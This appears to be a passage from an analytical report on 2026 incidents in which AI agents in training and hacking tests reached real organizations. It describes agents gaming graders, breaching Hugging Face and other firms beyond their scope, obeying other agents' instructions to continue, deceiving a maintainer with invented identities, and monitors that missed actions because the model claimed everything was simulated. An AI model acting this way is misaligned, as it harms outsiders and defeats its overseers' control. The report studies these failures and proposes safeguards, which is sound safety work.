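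The comparison with the original model is good evidence that the extra training caused the change. It is less clear how much of the effect came from the flaws in the environments and how much from the additional reinforcement learning itself. The public models suggest that the flaws matter, since they were also trained with reinforcement learning, but in environments that were screened more. A more direct test would be to train a second copy of the original model for the same amount on 80 sound environments.

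The experiment also used an unusually high share of flawed environments. All 80 allowed cheating, whereas Anthropic had flagged just over a tenth of its normal mix, and some of those had other faults. The experiment does not show how the effect depends on this share. If the effect grows in proportion to it, normal training would produce a much milder version, but if the effect appears only above some threshold, normal training might produce none.

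Anthropic's result shows that OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it cannot show what caused OpenAI's incidents, which involved different models and training. There is also some support from outside Anthropic. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, partly reproduced an earlier Anthropic result in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved elsewhere.

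### Rolling back and freezing training

Anthropic had been trying to remove flawed training environments before the incidents of summer 2026. In February it noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when its task mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from a saved copy and changed the environments.

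Restoring an earlier saved copy of the model removes whatever it learned after that copy was saved, so it is one of the few complete remedies for residual harm, provided somebody notices in time. It can't undo anything the agents did to outside systems, and the model would learn the same habits again unless developers repaired the training environments. Anthropic does not say how often the behaviour returned after the repairs.

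By spring, the company was creating environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass review again before use. It flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including cheating, broken tasks and faulty settings.

That figure measures how many faults the review found, not how much the models' behaviour improved. Some flawed environments passed the review, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 environments, 120 have flaws. If automated checks flag 100 of those and reviewers wrongly dismiss ten of the warnings, 30 flawed environments remain, and each may supply thousands of attempts.

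Anthropic suspects that this work prevented worse incidents. The 80-environment experiment makes that plausible, but nobody has trained the same production model with and without the freeze. In a September follow-up, Anthropic reported that its pre-release checks had not revealed misbehaviour as severe as it later found. It also expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance.

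### Pauses and monitoring

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Most training has since resumed, but some environments remain paused until they have a manual review or better monitoring. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to The Stack, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned run. A pause prevents training-time harm while it lasts, but any later benefit depends on what the developers change in the meantime.

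OpenAI's main change was to increase monitoring. It now requires an automated monitor to read the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. If the monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, an alert like the one of 27 June would have been harder to dismiss.

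Of these responses, monitoring has the strongest evidence, although that evidence comes from replays. OpenAI ran its current monitor on records of the July break-in and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI also replayed a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved while working inside the company. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones, and what they missed was minor. Neither test measured how well monitors catch new kinds of misbehaviour during training, and the first benefited from hindsight.

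If every alert during training lowers the agent's score, the agent may learn to avoid alerts instead of the behaviour that triggers them, a problem that ordinary monitoring does not have. Anthropic says it adapted its training monitor to avoid encouraging such evasion, but gives no figures on how well this works. One possible approach is to stop a flagged attempt and leave it out of the training data, so that it neither raises nor lowers the agent's score.

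### Rewarding agents for stopping

OpenAI is also expanding its use of graders that reward an agent for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This gives the agent something like the harmless option that Liaw and Plaut's theory of abstaining requires. OpenAI has not published measurements of the graders' effect. Anthropic reports experimental evidence that training environments designed to teach good conduct can substantially reduce reward hacking. This is encouraging, but Anthropic's experiments did not test OpenAI's graders.

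The earlier example of the missing file shows why such a reward might help and where it might fail. Unauthorized searching succeeded in five of 50 attempts, for an average reward of 0.1, so the agent would do better by stopping safely if that earned 0.5. But a more capable agent might find the answer in 70% of its searches and earn 0.7 on average. Stopping would then earn a higher average reward only if the grader caught more than about 29% of the stolen answers and gave them no reward.

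The reward could also encourage agents to give up too early. An agent that solves a difficult but sound task 30% of the time would get more reward by declaring it broken, if the grader accepted the claim. The grader therefore has to identify which tasks are impossible, which is often unclear. Despite many attempts, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July security test, but the company still could not be sure that all 198 were impossible.

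## AI agents whose security tests reached real organizations

During stress tests of their hacking ability in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered the computer systems of organizations that had no part in the tests.

### Why developers lower safeguards for these tests

A model that can find and exploit software flaws can help a company repair its systems or help a criminal break into them. Developers measure this ability before release to decide which safeguards the public version needs. A common format is "capture the flag", in which the model must break into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. OpenAI's July test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks built from flaws in real software. In each task, the agent received an input that triggers a flaw and had to develop a working attack.

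Public models refuse many such requests, and separate programs called classifiers block others. If developers left these safeguards on, the test would measure the safeguards along with the ability. A model that can solve 60 of 100 tasks but refuses half of them at random would score about 30, and its developer might then choose weaker protections than the model needs. A criminal who later got past the refusals could use the model's full ability.

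OpenAI (2026) therefore reduced its models' tendency to refuse and ran the July test without the classifiers that protect its public products. Anthropic's models kept their safety training but ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this is safe only if the test is properly contained.

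Security tests also strain containment more than most tests do. Anthropic says that they favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that developers run them many thousands of times.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July, after agents had caused an outage in its package service. Agents that were supposed to work alone soon set up a new message board and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also took passwords and keys for several of its systems, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They altered another private repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's released software.

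The agents also found access keys exposed on the internet and used them to access four accounts on four other online services. OpenAI reports that its own customers' data was not affected.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and contained it without knowing who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He was requesting remediation, so the figure is a poor guide to what the breach cost.

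OpenAI took more than a week to realize that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data had been affected. On 19 July, eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity. This was a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, where they gained administrator control of a research cluster that day. Investigators connected the two events on 20 July, and might have taken longer if the agents had not also attacked OpenAI. The company announced its involvement on 21 July.

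### Unsolved tasks and a misunderstood grader

The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Relative to their numbers, unsolved tasks came up about 47 times as often as the others:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47$$

This is strong evidence that the unsolved tasks mattered, but it doesn't show that impossibility alone caused the behaviour. An agent that can't solve its task keeps working longer than one that can, so it has more time to find the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when allowed more reasoning. Testers could separate the effect of impossibility from the effect of extra time by giving some agents long, difficult tasks with known solutions.

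The best outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR and Redwood Research. It estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task, but they had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the grader to check how they had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents broke into another company mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how flags were obtained, so the break-in did not raise the agents' scores.

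In its first statement, in July, OpenAI said the models were trying to get the test's solutions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the break-in as an effort to cover up cheating. This is closer to the finding by Wijk and colleagues that the agents were trying to make their flags look legitimately earned.

Some agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and refused. Others raised the same objection but continued after another agent posted a message telling them to go ahead. OpenAI says its agents were not careful enough about whom they worked with, and it is building training tasks that teach them to distrust unauthorized instructions.

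The outside investigation had limits besides its few days on site. Its three authors had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyze, so they left much of the work to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact their report, though they say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a fourth in a set of runs that the first review had missed. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work.

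All seven used capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside company. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

| Model | What led it to outsiders | Harm | What ended the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its target, and the command for giving up did not work | Entered another organization's machine, changed settings and read one person's details | It used up its computing allowance |
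| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded user data and, in at least one run, deleted an account | In the run studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan relied on a public software library that it treated as simulated | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered one company's database | It ran out of time |
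| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into one outside system and downloaded files | It recognized a real company and stopped |

The malicious package was online for less than an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

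Anthropic's incidents resemble the Uber crash in Tempe because in both cases the testers switched off one protection and relied on another that they had not properly checked. In Anthropic's incidents, the missing check was simply whether the test machines could connect to the internet.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to security. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

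Finding all four incidents is reassuring, but four is a small sample for testing a search method. If the method had a 47% chance of finding each incident, it would still find all four about 5% of the time. A better check would be to hide a few dozen invented incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

### Two explanations from the same company

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. Claude had been told it was offline, so it had some reason to treat everything it reached as part of the exercise. Anthropic also noted that its newest model, an internal research model, stopped once it identified a target as real.

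By September, Anthropic had identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way allows it to continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to complete a narrow task. The company says its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because they relied on Claude's own statements about its beliefs.

In one experiment, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the original had received during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding record. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the original had clearly said so about only 1%. The model could therefore recognize the evidence but rarely did so while pursuing its plan.

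The researchers also used resampling to test what influenced the model's actions. They cut a transcript off at a chosen point, changed one detail the model had just seen, and let it continue many times. A second model simulated the results of any further commands, and another judged what the first model did.

In continuations from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, it wrote that the target might be real about 11% of the time, rising to about 88% when there were stronger signs that the internet was real. It went ahead in about 45% of continuations either way. When a line in the results explicitly stated that the system was on the public internet, it never went ahead by the original route, but in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

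Opus 4.7 responded to a different kind of evidence. It had recognized that the company was real but assumed the exercise included it. It acted against the company in about 69% of continuations from the unmodified record. Adding a web domain registration record that made the company look more real, by showing that the business was years old, barely changed this share. A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

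Resampling also made the July account of the internal research model stopping less encouraging. When researchers replayed the moment at which the model had stopped, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, half of the runs would still be going after about 120 actions. Anthropic notes that the decisions may not be independent, in which case some runs might never stop.

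These experiments have weaknesses. The continuations start from a record that already contains bad behaviour, which may encourage more of it. Language models graded most of the results, and Anthropic was investigating its own products. Still, comparing edited and unedited versions of the same transcript gives much better evidence than the model's own explanation.

The two explanations are compatible. No outsider would have been harmed without the open connection, and it might have done little damage if the models had been more careful. Which explanation matters more depends on the incident. The early Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times but a broken command prevented it, so the operational failure explains more in that case. It is hard to explain by a wrong setting why Mythos 5 spent hours trying to obtain an email address, a phone number and money for its plan.

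METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred. The initial agreement was for eight weeks and could be extended. No report from that investigation appears to have come out by early December 2026. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, is separate and relied solely on Anthropic's own risk report, so it can't substitute for an investigation of the incidents.

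### British tests with the internet left on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access because they needed to download tools and because it wanted to know what a capable human attacker could do with such agents. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions in total against real people and organizations.

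Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created. Most of the actions were part of one connected effort, so the true difference between the models could be smaller or larger than in these counts.

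In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used several invented identities to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of lasting damage, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome. The people the agents deceived also lost time to a test they didn't know about.

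The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. Nobody was watching the test itself as it ran. AISI says it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as models improved.

Some of the instructions were faulty and made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. This probably encouraged the agents to look elsewhere, but it doesn't fully explain their behavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

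Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express reported that Google's model entered the systems of three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

### Why the rates can't be compared

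Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate was one in 12, which is about 1,900 times as high, even though Mythos 5 took part in both sets of tests. The main reason is probably that the two rates measure different things. Roughly,

$$\frac{\text{harmful runs}}{\text{all runs}}=P(\text{way out})\times P(\text{harmful action}\mid\text{way out})$$

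AISI provided a way out in every run. Anthropic's denominator consists of runs in which Claude *could* have obtained access, but many of them may have offered no practical way to do so.

A hypothetical comparison shows how misleading this can be. One laboratory's sandbox has an opening to the internet in one run out of 1,000, and its agents misuse that opening 20% of the time. Another laboratory gives its agents internet access in every run, and they misuse it 8% of the time. The second laboratory's rate of harmful runs is 400 times as high, although its agents are less than half as likely to misuse internet access when they have it.

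The tests also differed in difficulty, length and choice of model. AISI counted actions as well as runs, while Anthropic reported only incidents above a certain severity. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but its 700 attackers shared information, so their attacks are closer to one large incident than to 700 separate ones. A fair comparison would give several models the same tasks, network and time limit.

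### Rules for running security tests

In August, Anthropic asked every outside organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow rules on isolation, scope, solvable tasks and live monitoring. It also adopted these rules internally.

Tests should have no internet access by default, and testers should confirm this before each test. This rule has the clearest support because it would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. It would not have been enough at OpenAI, which had checked its sandbox but did not know about flaws in the package service. Anthropic therefore also asks testers to have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

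Such a trial needs many runs. If an agent would escape in one run out of 1,000, then 100 runs have only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem, and it takes about 3,000 to reach 95%. OpenAI responded by adding several independent barriers, so that a single unknown flaw is less likely to let an agent escape.

Testers should state which targets and actions are permitted, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If the connection turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but the false claim gives the model a reason to misread what it finds.

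Anthropic's resampling suggests that the wording helps but that its effect fades. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the task was the most recent text in its context, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Some of these runs contained almost 2,000 actions, so an instruction given once at the start may have little influence by the end. Testers could repeat the instruction automatically, although nobody has shown how well this works over a whole run.

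Testers should confirm that every task has a solution, because agents with impossible tasks tend to look for one elsewhere. The message board at OpenAI and the two Anthropic incidents in which the target became unreachable support this rule. But the rule conflicts with one purpose of the tests, which is to find out whether a model can do what no earlier model could. A task that nobody has solved may be impossible, or it may be the one developers need for that purpose.

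Giving agents a working way to quit a task would reduce this conflict. Researchers replayed the internal model's run with an added instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. In every replay, the model quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. This option also helps when a task becomes impossible partway through, which no check beforehand can rule out.

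Training can make models more willing to stop. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure. It released a version trained without those tasks, because employees found it more usable and early evidence suggested that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more tasks of this kind averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The scores come from 12 simulated scenarios, so they don't show how much real harm the training would have prevented.

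A monitor should follow the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic in real time, and stop the run if the agent leaves its permitted scope. This could have shortened all of these incidents. Reviewing transcripts only afterwards can help people notify victims, but it can't prevent the intrusion.

### Would ordinary safeguards have prevented the incidents?

After the incidents, both companies tested safeguards on them. OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model attacks computers outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products. Those instructions encourage models to stay within bounds.

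The word "could" describes a best case, not an average. A drop in the individual rate also offers less protection when agents cooperate. If the drop had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. With far fewer helpers, they might have failed, but a single success would have been available to every agent that read the message board.

Anthropic ran its existing safeguards on the transcripts of the three incidents it studied most closely. The classifiers on its public models would have blocked all three, but the opening instructions for an offensive exercise triggered them, so they would have blocked the tests as well. This kind of safeguard works well for public use but can't be used in tests that measure hacking ability.

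A more selective safeguard checks each action that Claude's coding product is about to take. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, and Anthropic thinks those denials would have been enough to stop the harm. It would have denied only 7% of the internal research model's actions, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary exercise.

A monitor that reviews transcripts after a run flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model repeatedly stated that everything was simulated and the monitor also treated this as true. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left its actions, the monitor flagged about 50%. For the internal research model, including the reasoning helped, because the monitor relied on the model's own remarks about the harm it had caused. Testers would therefore do better to run two monitors, one with the reasoning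 and one without, and to investigate an alert from either.

Anthropic says its newest monitor, which blocks attempts to leave a sandbox as they happen, reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents. But the monitor's designers already knew about the incidents, so this is a weaker test than one using behaviour they hadn't seen.

The company also tested newer models in simulated versions of the incidents. In one set of simulations, the models could solve a capture-the-flag task only by going outside the permitted scope.

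| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox, in a separate set of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two newest models did much better than Mythos 5 on both measures, but they improved on the older Opus models only at staying inside the sandbox. Opus 4.7 and an early version of Opus 4.6 had both entered real systems, so a rate of 21% or 22% in this simulation does not show that a model is safe.

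The percentages don't predict how often the models would misbehave in practice, because an automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often similar conditions arise. Whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful, it had correctly described the setting as simulated. The models might be more careful with real targets, but Mythos 5 had wrongly described the real internet as simulated.

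### Realism against containment

A completely sealed test may underestimate what a model can do for a criminal with access to the whole internet. An open test gives a better estimate but exposes outsiders to an agent whose abilities are still unknown. In AISI's incident, that exposure was large even though the agents never tried to break out of their sandbox.

Several protections make a test only slightly less realistic. A model can still show how well it attacks its assigned target when it is told to attack nothing else, has a working command for giving up, or is watched by a monitor that reacts only when it leaves its scope. The classifiers, by contrast, block the ability that the test is supposed to measure. OpenAI and AISI could therefore have kept far more protection in place without defeating the purpose of their tests, although they would need to check that it did not lower the scores.

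Whether to allow internet access is harder to decide. AISI plans to restrict which parts of the internet its agents can reach and to require a reason for granting access. Anthropic will allow access for unreleased models only after working with the testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that leaves its scope. Neither has published a measurement of how much internet access raises a model's score.

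Testers could make that measurement fairly easily by giving an agent the same tasks twice, once in a sealed sandbox stocked with common tools and once with access to a short list of approved sites. If the scores were similar, access would have no benefit to weigh against the risk to outsiders. If access raised the scores substantially, testers would have an argument for it, but they would still be imposing the risk on people like the volunteer who had to turn away an invented crowd.
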